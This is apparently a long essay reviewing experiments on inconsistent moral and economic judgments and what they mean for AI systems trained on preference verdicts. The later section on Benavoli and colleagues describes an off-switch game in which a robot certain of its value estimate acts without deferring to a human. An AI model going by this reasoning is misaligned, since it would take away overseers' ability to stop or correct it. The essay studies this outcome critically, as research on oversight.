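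Guzmán and colleagues counted violations of the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which economists use to check whether a set of choices could come from maximising a single function. In one scenario, a participant could spare 1 million civilians and save 3 million soldiers, or spare no civilians and save 7 million soldiers. In another, sparing 1 million civilians meant saving 4 million soldiers, and sparing none meant saving 6 million. Someone who spares the civilians only in the first scenario violates the axiom, because they give up saving 4 million soldiers to spare the civilians but then refuse to give up saving 2 million. No ranking on which it is better to save more people of either kind is consistent with both choices. The mistake resembles preferring kidney patient B to the improved version of A, and then preferring the original A to B.

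The table gives the results for the version in which neither group was willing, with three sets of simulated judges for comparison.

| Judges | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who made compromises | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated: a violation-free participant with one answer changed at random | 39% | 76% | 1 |
| Simulated: each answer copied from a random participant | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
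| Simulated: random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |

In the other two versions, 77% and 78% of participants never violated the axiom. People who always sacrificed every civilian, or always sacrificed none, could not violate it, so those who compromised provide the better test. Those who compromised made up 71% of participants across the two versions each person saw.

If all participants had shared one trade-off and varied only through error, a simulated judge with answers copied from random participants would be about as consistent as a real one. The simulated judges had a median of 45 violations, and the real ones had none. Much of the variation in these verdicts was therefore stable disagreement between people, and fitting a single temperature to the pooled answers would misrepresent it as unreliability.

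The results are also hard to reconcile with judges who draw a fresh weight for every question from a wide range. To produce the violation described above, a judge who simply added up weighted lives would have to count a civilian as worth more than four soldiers in one scenario and fewer than two in the other. Most participants seem to have kept a fairly steady trade-off throughout each version. The sharp-fact view can explain this if they all tracked the same fact with different biases, the vagueness view if each settled on one sharpening, and Rabinowicz's model of parity if each kept to one permissible preference.

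The trade-off was steady but depended on the story. Guzmán and colleagues fitted a function to the average answers, with weights for civilians and soldiers that sum to one. Civilians had a weight of 0.49 when they had supported the war, 0.61 when neither group was willing, and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. Across the two versions each person answered, 69% of people never spared more civilians when the civilians had supported the war, or saved more soldiers when the soldiers had volunteered.

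Consistency of this kind doesn't prove that participants were weighing lives. Someone who always saved half the civilians and half the soldiers would satisfy the axiom, because those choices maximise the product of the two numbers. The average participant did not follow this rule, since people saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. Participants also had to pick an outcome every time, so they could not report that two outcomes were unrankable. Verdicts on the war may have been so much steadier because that dilemma involves two stated quantities, whereas the kidney patients differed in up to eight features.

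### Verdicts that depend on the task

A person who is consistent when asked in one way may still give the opposite verdict when asked in another. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (Lemli and Landy, 2025) reports three experiments on this, with 500 participants in total. Participants compared two cancer treatment programmes, one that saved more patients and one that caused less suffering. In some tasks, they chose the more ethical programme or rated each one. In a matching task, they filled in a missing number to make the two programmes equally ethical.

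Suppose the painful programme saves 60 of every 100 patients and the gentler one saves 50. A participant might choose the gentler programme, but say in the matching task that the painful one would need to save only 55 to be equally ethical. That answer implies that the painful programme is better at 60. Lemli and Landy found reversals in this direction, both between groups and within the same people. Participants gave survival more weight in matching than in choice or rating, and more weight when they saw the programmes side by side than when they saw them one after the other.

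Random error around a fixed value gap does not explain a consistent shift towards survival in one task. Either the task changes the gap or it introduces a bias. Lemli and Landy regard the reversals as irrational, because no treatment can be both more and less ethical than another. Someone who believes in a sharp fact would agree, but would have to say which task gives the right answer, and the data do not show which. On a vagueness view, the tasks may lead people to use different sharpenings. A believer in parity could say that the tasks lead people to different permissible preferences, although neither programme is more ethical.

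The matching task also requires participants to give the survival rate at which the programmes are exactly equal. According to the small improvement argument, there may be no such rate, because the programmes could be on a par or incomparable over a range of rates. Participants who answer anyway might be choosing a number from the middle of that range. Researchers could check this by asking for the lowest and highest rates at which neither programme is more ethical.

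### Kidney verdicts with a coin on offer

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) let some participants avoid choosing between kidney patients who differed in age, drinking and number of young dependents. In a pilot study with 15 questions, one group had to choose a patient, while another could also answer "flip a coin".

| Group | Majority's patient | Other patient | Coin |
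|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose (60 people) | 83% | 17% | not offered |
| Coin allowed (62 people) | 62% | 8% | 30% |

If people who chose the coin were evenly torn, dividing their answers equally between the patients should reproduce the forced-choice result. An equal split gives the majority's patient only 77%, and McElfresh and colleagues found that the difference from the forced-choice result was statistically significant. To match that result, about 71% of the coin answers would have to go to the majority's patient, assuming the two groups were otherwise alike. This counts against the idea that people who decline to rank two patients pick at random when they have to choose. Many of them apparently lean towards one patient but would rather not act on it. Either a small value gap or a shifting weight whose average slightly favours one side could explain the lean.

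Choosing a coin flip need not mean that the patients are unrankable. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When participants had to choose between them, they overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker. When they could flip a coin instead, most preferred to do so. No considerations conflict here, since one patient is ahead on the only feature that differs, just as A+ is ahead of A. Participants may have thought that one drink should not decide who gets a kidney, or they may have wanted to avoid responsibility. Because they were asked who should receive the kidney, they could favour a coin flip while believing that one patient's claim was slightly stronger. A researcher who read every choice of a coin flip as a report of incomparability would conclude that even A and A+ cannot be ranked.

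In a larger study, 264 people made 40 comparisons each, and half of them could flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models of indecision to each of the 106 people who used the coin. The best model for 29 of them was one in which people flip when the patients' values are close, and for 22 it was one in which people flip when both patients have strong claims. A general-purpose neural network was best for 30, but it typically did much worse than the simpler models on new questions.

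McElfresh and colleagues connect the model of close values with Chang's idea of parity. The model is closer to limited discernment, because options on a par can differ greatly in value on Chang's account. They also tested a model of conflict, in which a person decides only if one patient is ahead on every feature by some fitted margin. It was not the best model for any participant, but it is a severe version of the idea. A judge with a shifting weight will choose confidently between patients whose advantages conflict if one advantage is large enough, and they did not test a model of that kind.

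Some reversals may come from a judge's priorities about a whole set of decisions rather than from the two patients being compared. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that people can have such priorities. For example, a judge who wants neither young nor old patients to lose out overall might choose the younger patient at first and the older one when shown the same pair again. A noise model would count this as error, though the judge has a consistent aim.

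Flanigan and Si also separate conflict, where strong priorities favour different options (one's mother or a thousand strangers), from indifference, where no priority favours either (an old sandwich or a plastic bag). In their simulations, a learner needed considerably fewer questions to work out a person's priorities if the person could report indecision, even without saying which kind it was. But Flanigan and Si built both states into the simulated people, so the results show that such reports would be useful if people have these states, but not how often they do.

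### Gambles that people decline to rank

Economists have studied refusals to rank in more detail, using choices that participants make for themselves. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked 639 people to compare gambles that paid different amounts depending on whether a dictionary's word of the day was a verb. In one half of the experiment, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say they did not know how they ranked them. In the other half, they had to choose one gamble from each of the same pairs. To encourage careful answers in the unforced half, the researchers estimated each person's preferences from their rankings, excluding "don't know" answers, and then chose a gamble for them based on that estimate.

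Among these participants, 39% said at least once that they did not know, but such answers made up only about 3% of comparisons. People distinguished not knowing from equality, since 93% ranked two identical gambles the same and fewer than 1% said they did not know. The pay-outs also differed more, on average, in pairs that people could not rank than in pairs that they ranked the same. This pattern fits conflict between considerations better than a failure to notice small differences, though it would also arise if people perceived differences more precisely between similar gambles.

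Missing information was not the main cause. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact probability of winning, 37% still reported at least one pair they could not rank. The researchers conclude that people were mostly unsure how much risk they wanted to take. Similarly, a kidney judge might know every medical fact and still be unsure how much waiting time should count.

Forcing people to choose made them less consistent. Violations of transitivity rose from 1.7% in the unforced half to 4.0% in the forced half. The effect may be modest, because the unforced figure covers only strict rankings and rises to 3.3% when rankings of "exactly the same" are included. Of the violations under forced choice, 29% involved a pair that the person had elsewhere called equal or unrankable, but so did 22% of the choices that obeyed transitivity.

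Participants also reversed 14% of their strict rankings between the two halves, which is within the range that Keswani and colleagues found for kidney patients. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these people lacked a settled ranking and did not realise it. Their evidence is that the pairs people reversed most often were also the pairs that others most often declined to rank, with correlations of about 0.8. If every reversal counts as a missing ranking and none as ordinary error, 98% of participants had incomplete preferences. A noise model also predicts this correlation if people tend to decline to rank options that are close in value.

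Putting off a choice is another way of not ranking. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues let some participants pay a small cost to delay choosing between headsets. According to Nielsen and Rigotti, 35% did so, and the participants allowed to delay chose more coherently than those who had to choose at once. For most of those who delayed, a model with transitive but incomplete preferences explained the data better than the standard model of rational choice.

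Indecision is easy to confuse with indifference in such experiments. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people select as many pairs of gift cards as they liked from each of 50 menus. One menu determined each person's reward, and anyone who had selected everything on it received one of its pairs at random. Gerasimou interprets selecting everything as indifference, and 71% of participants did it at least once. Of the 100 people whose choices came reasonably close to following a single ranking, 83% were indifferent between at least two options. But a person who couldn't rank the cards might also have selected them all. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou describes a later experiment that includes both forced and free choice and still lets people select several options. When participants are free not to choose,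 those who are undecided have less reason to select everything.

### Hesitation where an exact answer exists

People also decline to rank options when there is certainly a right answer. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) asked 218 people to bet on which of two shapes had the larger area. Participants could bet on one shape or let chance decide between them, at odds they chose. They also stated what chance of winning would make a lottery worth as much to them as each bet. They could give a single figure or a range, such as 45 to 55%.

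Participants randomised between the shapes in 63% of rounds. In 32% of these cases, they gave a single figure of 50% for both bets, which suggests indifference. Another 38% were consistent with hedging, where a person has a complete ranking but prefers to spread the risk because the odds are unknown. Halevy and colleagues attribute the remaining 30% to an inability to rank the bets, since none of the complete rankings they considered could explain these cases.

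Two of the rounds resemble the contrast between simple and conflicting moral cases. Participants compared two squares in one round and two rectangles in the other. The differences in area were nearly the same, and people identified the larger shape about equally often, 58% of the time for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. But half gave 50% for both bets on the squares, while only 18% did so for the rectangles. At least one answer was a range in 32% of cases for the squares and 54% for the rectangles. Comparing squares requires judging only one length for each shape, while comparing rectangles requires combining two. The second attribute made people less willing to call the options evenly matched, even though measuring the shapes would have shown which was larger in both rounds.

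This result helps the sharp-fact view. Its defenders can accept that judges find some kidney patients unrankable rather than equal, without concluding that the patients have no ranking. But the result does not show that moral cases resemble rectangles, since the right answer about the rectangles was certain only because we know how to measure area.

Economists disagree about how often people randomise because they cannot rank the options. Halevy and colleagues object to Nielsen and Rigotti's method because it does not guarantee that honest answers earn the most, and because participants could not teach the algorithm that they would rather randomise. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney ran an experiment to separate the leading explanations of why people mix options, and found that random variation in choice accounted for most cases and incomplete preferences for only a small proportion. This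 result is more favourable to a noise model, though a shifting weight is also a form of random variation.

The rates from these experiments are a poor guide to moral verdicts. Someone choosing a gamble has authority over what they want and receives the pay-out, while someone judging between kidney patients has neither that authority nor a stake in the result. Nobody can reward a moral verdict for being correct. Kidney patients are also harder to compare than simple gambles, and when Nielsen and Rigotti made some gambles complicated and withheld some of the amounts, the share of people who reported an unrankable pair rose from 39% to 76%. The effect of forced choice is more likely to extend to moral verdicts, since it appeared with both gambles and headsets. The kidney studies do not test it directly, because people who could choose a coin flip were in a separate group from people who could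 not, and each person saw a given pair too few times to reveal reversals.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies had the same people judge A, A+ and B repeatedly, both with and without permission not to rank. Such an experiment would need to tailor the patients to each participant. Researchers could estimate each person's weights from about 60 comparisons, the number in one of Keswani and colleagues' sessions. They could then construct a conflicting pair, A and B, between which that person's choices should split about evenly, and a pair with an equally small gap but little conflict. A+ would be A with an extra week of life, and further versions would add six months or three years.

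Judges should see each pair at least ten times, spread over several sessions and hidden among other comparisons. In some sessions, they would have to say whose claim is stronger. In others, they could also answer "exactly equal", "cannot be ranked" or "don't know". Every judge should do both kinds of session, in random order, and say separately who should receive the kidney, with a lottery as one of the options. This would distinguish people who favour a lottery because it is fair from those who see no ranking. The instructions should also tell judges to treat each pair as the only decision they will make, to discourage the balancing that Flanigan and Si describe.

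Ten repetitions of A+ against A would be enough to test a single temperature. If that temperature predicted that a judge would choose A+ 52% of the time, the chance of choosing it ten times out of ten would be about 1 in 700. It is much harder to measure how a small improvement affects the comparison with B. Reliably telling a rate of 60% from one of 50% takes about 190 repetitions, which is too many to ask of one person. Researchers would have to combine results from several judges or rely on the larger improvements.

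The experiment should vary time and information independently. Judges might have ten seconds for some comparisons and unlimited time for others, and half of the judges could receive a full description of what organ rejection and years of waiting involve. If the description reduced both reversals and answers of "cannot be ranked", ordinary ignorance would be a good explanation of much of the hesitation. If only extra time reduced them, the next step would be to check whether the judges' verdicts converged. Judges who are correcting slips about a shared fact should move closer to one another, while judges who are each choosing a permissible weight could become more consistent without agreeing more.

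The same judges could also compare rectangles, which can be ranked exactly, partly bald heads, which are an example of vagueness, and desserts, which are an example of Chang's hard choices. If being forced to choose, time and information affected verdicts on kidney patients in the same way as verdicts on rectangles, the case that the patients have no ranking would be weaker. If the verdicts on patients instead resembled those on heads or desserts, philosophers who disagree about baldness or desserts would still draw different conclusions.

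Finally, the researchers could look for judges who prefer B to A+ and later prefer A to B, and show them both answers. Judges who see no need to change either answer would be treating the patients as Chang does, not as the vagueness view requires, though this would not prove that they are right to keep both answers.

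## What the choice of reading does to an AI system trained on moral verdicts

No experiment has yet shown which account of split verdicts is right, but anyone who trains an AI system on moral verdicts adopts one in practice. Benavoli and colleagues describe the usual procedure for language models, the systems behind chatbots. The model writes two answers to a question, and a person says which is better. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which scores each answer, and then retrain the language model to write answers with high scores. The scores play the role of V, and a noise model links them to people's verdicts. People have to pick one answer and cannot say that they are unable to rank the two.

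### Turning a split into a rule

Suppose a hospital trained a system in this way on verdicts about kidney patients, and 62% of the verdicts favoured patient A over patient B. A system that maximises V treats the other 38% as errors and picks A every time. In 10,000 similar cases, individual judges would give about 3,800 kidneys to patients like B, while the system would give them none.

On the sharp-fact view, this can be a great improvement. If 101 judges each have an independent 62% chance of naming the patient with the stronger claim, the majority is right about 99% of the time. On the vagueness view, the system has adopted one sharpening and applied it to everyone, and more verdicts would not make A's claim determinately stronger. If the patients are on a par, the 62% is only a measure of how common one permissible preference was among these judges, and a panel with different habits could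 have produced the opposite rule.

When verdicts split evenly, the system gives A and B the same value, so an extra day of life for A decides every such case in A's favour. If the small improvement argument is sound, A's claim is still not stronger than B's, and the ranking exists only because the system puts every patient on one scale.

### Giving steady judges more weight

A fitted temperature also affects how much each judge counts. In the logistic model, the information one verdict carries about a small value gap is proportional to 1/T², so halving a judge's temperature makes each of their verdicts count four times as much. Methods that estimate a separate temperature for each judge apply this weighting automatically.

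The weighting makes sense if steady judges are steady because they see the facts clearly, but a judge who always picks the younger patient also has a temperature near zero. Keswani and colleagues found that people who spread their weight over more features were less consistent. Suppose that, on pairs with the same value gap, a judge who relies on two features gives their usual answer 90% of the time, and a judge who relies on eight does so 74% of the time. The second judge then has about twice the first's temperature, and their verdicts count for less than a quarter as much. On the sharp-fact view, the gain in accuracy may justify this. On the other views, the second judge may have made no mistake, and the system has reduced their influence because they weighed more considerations.

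### Asking again

Many learning systems choose their own questions, and an evenly split pair is an obvious choice because its next verdict is the hardest to predict. If the true rate for A is 51%, measuring it to within one percentage point takes about 9,600 verdicts. On the sharp-fact view, a hospital might think it worthwhile to collect that many. If the comparison is vague or the patients are on a par, those verdicts would show the judges' habits in more detail without settling whose claim is stronger.

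A system that always asked about its least predictable pair would return to this one indefinitely. A better-designed system would choose questions by how much the answers could change its estimates, and would eventually stop asking about this pair. But it would still record the patients as almost exactly equal, which is false if they are on a par.

### When forced choices make deferring look pointless

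Benavoli and colleagues show that forced choices can also affect whether a system accepts supervision. They study a game, introduced by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a robot assists one person and aims only to do well by that person's values. The robot can carry out a new option at once, do nothing, or defer. If it defers, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off and keeps the status quo.

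Suppose the status quo is to give the kidney to B, and the robot proposes A, who is 22 points ahead on years of life and 18 points behind on waiting time. With equal weights, A leads by 2. By Lemma 4, a judge whose weights vary as in the earlier example will pick A only 69% of the time if forced to choose. A robot certain of the 2-point lead expects to gain 2 by acting at once and 0.69 × 2 ≈ 1.4 by deferring to the judge. It therefore acts without asking, although the judge has made no mistake.

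Uncertainty changes the calculation because a person can block proposals that the robot has misjudged. The table gives the expected gain over the status quo when the robot's best estimate of the lead is 2. The last column treats variation in the judge's weights as random error with a standard deviation of 4.

| Standard deviation of the robot's estimate | Acting at once | Deferring to someone who never errs | Deferring to someone who seems error-prone |
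|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

For a robot, deferring to a person who never errs is always at least as good as acting alone. But if communication carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty will not defer even to that person. If the person seems error-prone, the robot has reason to defer only when it is uncertain enough. In 1,000 simulated games, each with 30 noisy comparisons to learn from, a robot that kept only a single best estimate of the person's values never deferred, while robots that also represented their uncertainty sometimes did.

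Benavoli and colleagues let the person say that two options are incomparable. The robot keeps a separate score for each value and rules out an action only if another one dominates it. A rational person no longer looks error-prone to the robot, and deferring to them is never a dominated action.

This doesn't guarantee that the robot will defer. In the example, A is ahead on one value and behind on the other, so the person keeps the status quo. Deferring then has the same outcome as doing nothing, and giving A the kidney at once is neither better nor worse than that. The robot no longer has a reason to overrule the person, but it has no reason to consult them either. Benavoli and colleagues say that it stays undecided and takes no action, so a designer who wanted it to ask would have to add a rule for that. The new answer also doesn't help people who do make slips, because a robot that is certain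 one option is better on every value still has no reason to defer to them.

Benavoli and colleagues name utilitarianism, expected utility maximisation and Bayesian reasoning as the main assumptions behind the result. They also assume that the person reports their preferences honestly, that errors follow a bell curve, and that the person keeps the status quo unless the new option is better. A robot that is certain will refuse to defer even if it is wrong. That is a danger here because the 2-point lead depends on equal weights being the correct ones. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible, the lead doesn't exist and the robot is wrong to be certain of it.

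### Chang's Parity Framework

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines detect hard choices and hand them to people. Existing designs can allow for uncertainty, incomparability and vagueness, but Chang thinks parity differs from all three because something about the options themselves rules out flipping a coin.

A draft paper, *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025), develops this into what Chang calls the Parity Framework. A machine that chooses between two options can normally pick the first, pick the second or flip a coin. The framework adds a fourth output, "hard choice". In Chang's example, a hiring system finds that one candidate is more productive while another is more creative and works better in a team, so it flags the pair for a committee to review. If the committee commits to productivity on the firm's behalf, the system raises the weight of productivity just enough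 to put the first candidate ahead, and keeps the new weight for later cases. If the committee picks someone without committing to anything, the system records the pick but still treats such pairs as hard.

Chang argues that the committee must actually make the commitment, and that even a perfect prediction of it is no substitute, because commitments create reasons. The order of cases also matters, because each commitment changes which later cases the system flags. Chang welcomes this as a reflection of how people's values develop. But it is harder to accept in a hospital, where two patients with identical records could fare differently because of which hard case the committee saw first.

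The draft also disputes the common view that inconsistency in decisions is noise. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein compare unwanted variation in prison sentences and foster-care placements to shots scattered around a bullseye. Chang replies that there may be several bullseyes, because two foster homes can be on a par. She accepts that some of the variation may still be noise, so the framework needs a reliable way to tell noise from parity. The framework could be useful even to people who reject parity, since Chang suggests that a mathematical model with a fourth relation would probably allow other philosophical interpretations.

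*The Parity Model*, a page from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year, publicly funded AI safety project to build simplified "toy" versions. Chang leads it with the roboticist Nick Hawes, and the team includes the logician Kit Fine. One strand concerns recruitment, and another is a prototype app in which people enter a choice they face, learn whether it is hard, and consider what they might commit to. It is not yet clear how well such systems detect hard choices.

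### Wang's identification problem

Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, explains why standard designs could not detect incommensurable options. One method combines all of a system's objectives into a single weighted score. For any two options, either one scores higher or they tie, so no pair can come out as incommensurable. The other method lists every option that no alternative beats on all objectives at once, which includes too much. If one objective is to prevent the Holocaust and another is to eat cake, an option that achieves only the first and one that achieves only the second both make the list, though nobody finds that choice hard. Two bundles of fruit that a shopper values exactly equally can also both make the list.

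Wang also considers treating randomness in a system's own choices as a sign that a case is hard. An even split between two options or a high fitted temperature could come from uncertainty, equality or incommensurability, so neither shows which one is the cause.

The argument is convincing against optimisers that use a single score, but "optimisers cannot identify incommensurability" is too strong as a general claim. Wang's own remedy is to use a group of optimisers with different weights and mark a choice as hard when they disagree.

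Wang shares Chang's concern but criticises her proposal. He objects that Chang does not specify which kind of AI she means, although a chatbot can already describe a choice as hard and explain why. She also assumes that machines should recognise hard choices, though people have relied for decades on ordinary programs that can't. Wang adds that Chang defines hard choices in terms of reasons for action, which no existing AI system responds to. The most practical objection concerns speed, since a self-driving car that returned control to the driver at every hard choice would be useless and dangerous. Chang concedes in the draft that her framework will be too slow for some uses, but replies that areas full of hard choices are poorly suited to AI anyway. That reply is more convincing for hiring and organ allocation than for driving. Wang also thinks it is fine to pick arbitrarily in minor hard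 choices, such as whether to spend a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona.

### Language models and the kidney cases

Language models trained in the usual way seem more decisive than people. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave eight models from 2024 and 2025 the 14 forced choices from McElfresh and colleagues' pilot study, 60 times each. Across the 14 pairs, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority. For the models, the figure ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%.

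This compares many people with repeated answers from one model, and a single person asked 60 times might also give steady answers. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would consult one model over and over, so its range of answers is what matters in practice. Steadiness was also no sign of good judgement. In another of their experiments, two DeepSeek models always favoured the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking habits. A training method that gave low-temperature judges more weight would give such a model a lot of weight.

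Dickerson and colleagues then offered a coin flip as an option. People used it across most scenarios, but the models rarely did. Replacing the coin flip with "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

Finally, they fine-tuned (further trained) four smaller models on 3,960 decisions from 132 people, then tested the models on ten more decisions from each person.

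| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, forced choice | 54–58% | 69–77% |
| Correct predictions, coin allowed | 41–46% | 56–66% |
| Use of the coin | None | Substantial |

The models learned to express indecision, but mostly not in the cases where people did. More than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. Some of those misses may be unavoidable, since people choose the coin for various reasons and might not choose it again for the same pair of patients. But a system that flagged hard choices this badly would send committees many easy cases and decide most of the hard ones itself.

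### In defence of the plain noise model

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who want to move beyond the simple model, acknowledge that it is practical. Researchers have derived it from the effort needed to find out which option is best, and have extended it from choices to stated preferences, language and whole patterns of behaviour. Kim and colleagues' version predicted people's later decisions about self-driving cars. Shifting thresholds or weights produce nearly the same curve as random error, so someone who only wants to forecast what judges will say may lose little by using the simple model, whichever view of morality is correct.

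A hospital also has to give the kidney to someone. If A and B are on a par, choosing A is permissible, so a system that follows an artificial ranking makes no mistake in any one case. The ranking is still objectionable because patients like B lose every time, which a lottery would prevent.

The best argument for the noise model is that wrongly rejecting it does more harm than wrongly accepting it. Suppose a hospital decides there is no fact about which patient has the stronger claim to a kidney in 1,000 pairs, and flips coins. If one patient in each pair does have the stronger claim, the hospital will give about 500 kidneys to the wrong patient. With independent errors and 62% accuracy, the majority of 101 judges would do so only about seven times. A hospital that wrongly assumes there is a fact wastes its judges' time and may treat patients like B unfairly, but its research could still turn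 up medical information that matters. So it is reasonable to treat a new split as ordinary ignorance until better information and more time stop reducing it. The hospital need not act on the majority in the meantime, and can hold lotteries while its researchers keep looking.

### Remedies

The simplest change is to let judges answer "cannot rank". Benavoli and colleagues' result depends on this option, which also keeps arbitrary picks out of the training data. Wang doubts that ordinary people can tell incommensurability from equality and uncertainty, and thinks that relying on experts instead would be unrepresentative. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants did distinguish equality from not knowing how they ranked two gambles, which partly answers the worry. It is much less clear whether people can distinguish a ranking they don't know from one that doesn't exist.

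Language models can also misuse an answer such as "not enough information". In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four newer models, including GPT-5.2, incomplete information about what someone preferred. When the models could not tell from this information which of two bundles of items the person preferred, they nearly always favoured the bundle with the best single item, even if the other bundle had 20 items. Adding a "not enough information" option helped on some tasks, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet also chose it when the answer was available. These questions were about missing information, so they are easier than questions about whether a ranking exists.

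Another remedy is to let the noise vary from pair to pair. A judge who wavers between A and B but always prefers A+ to A would then no longer count as generally unreliable. This improves predictions and the weighting of judges, but the system still learns a single ranking and acts on it, and the deferral problem remains. Even if the robot in the example above had an exact model of why the judge's verdicts varied, its expected result would still be better without asking.

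A more thorough change is to give the system a set of rankings. Benavoli and colleagues simulated a person with two separate values who could select more than one option from a menu. Their method recovered each value's ranking of 60 options from 100 such choices. Wang's version uses several reward models with slightly different weights. The system ranks one option above another only if all the models do, and flags the choice as hard if their rankings conflict.

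Suppose the reward models' weights on years of life range from 0.4 to 0.6, as before. If A is 10 points ahead of B on years of life and 10 behind on waiting time, some models rank A higher and others rank B higher. The models remain split if A's lead on years of life grows to 10.2 points, but at 16 points they all rank A higher.

Choosing the range of weights is difficult. If A's lead is 13, the models disagree when the weights run from 0.4 to 0.6 but agree when they run from 0.45 to 0.55. The spread of people's verdicts can't show which range is right, because it also reflects haste, habit and who happened to take part. Using a set of rankings doesn't by itself commit anyone to incommensurability, since the same set could represent rival guesses about one correct weighting. When the rankings conflict, the system should look for more evidence if one weighting is correct, but hand the case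 to a person or a lottery if several are permissible. Developers who don't know which is true should at least keep each judge's repeated answers and refusals to rank, because a single averaged score discards the evidence they would need to find out.
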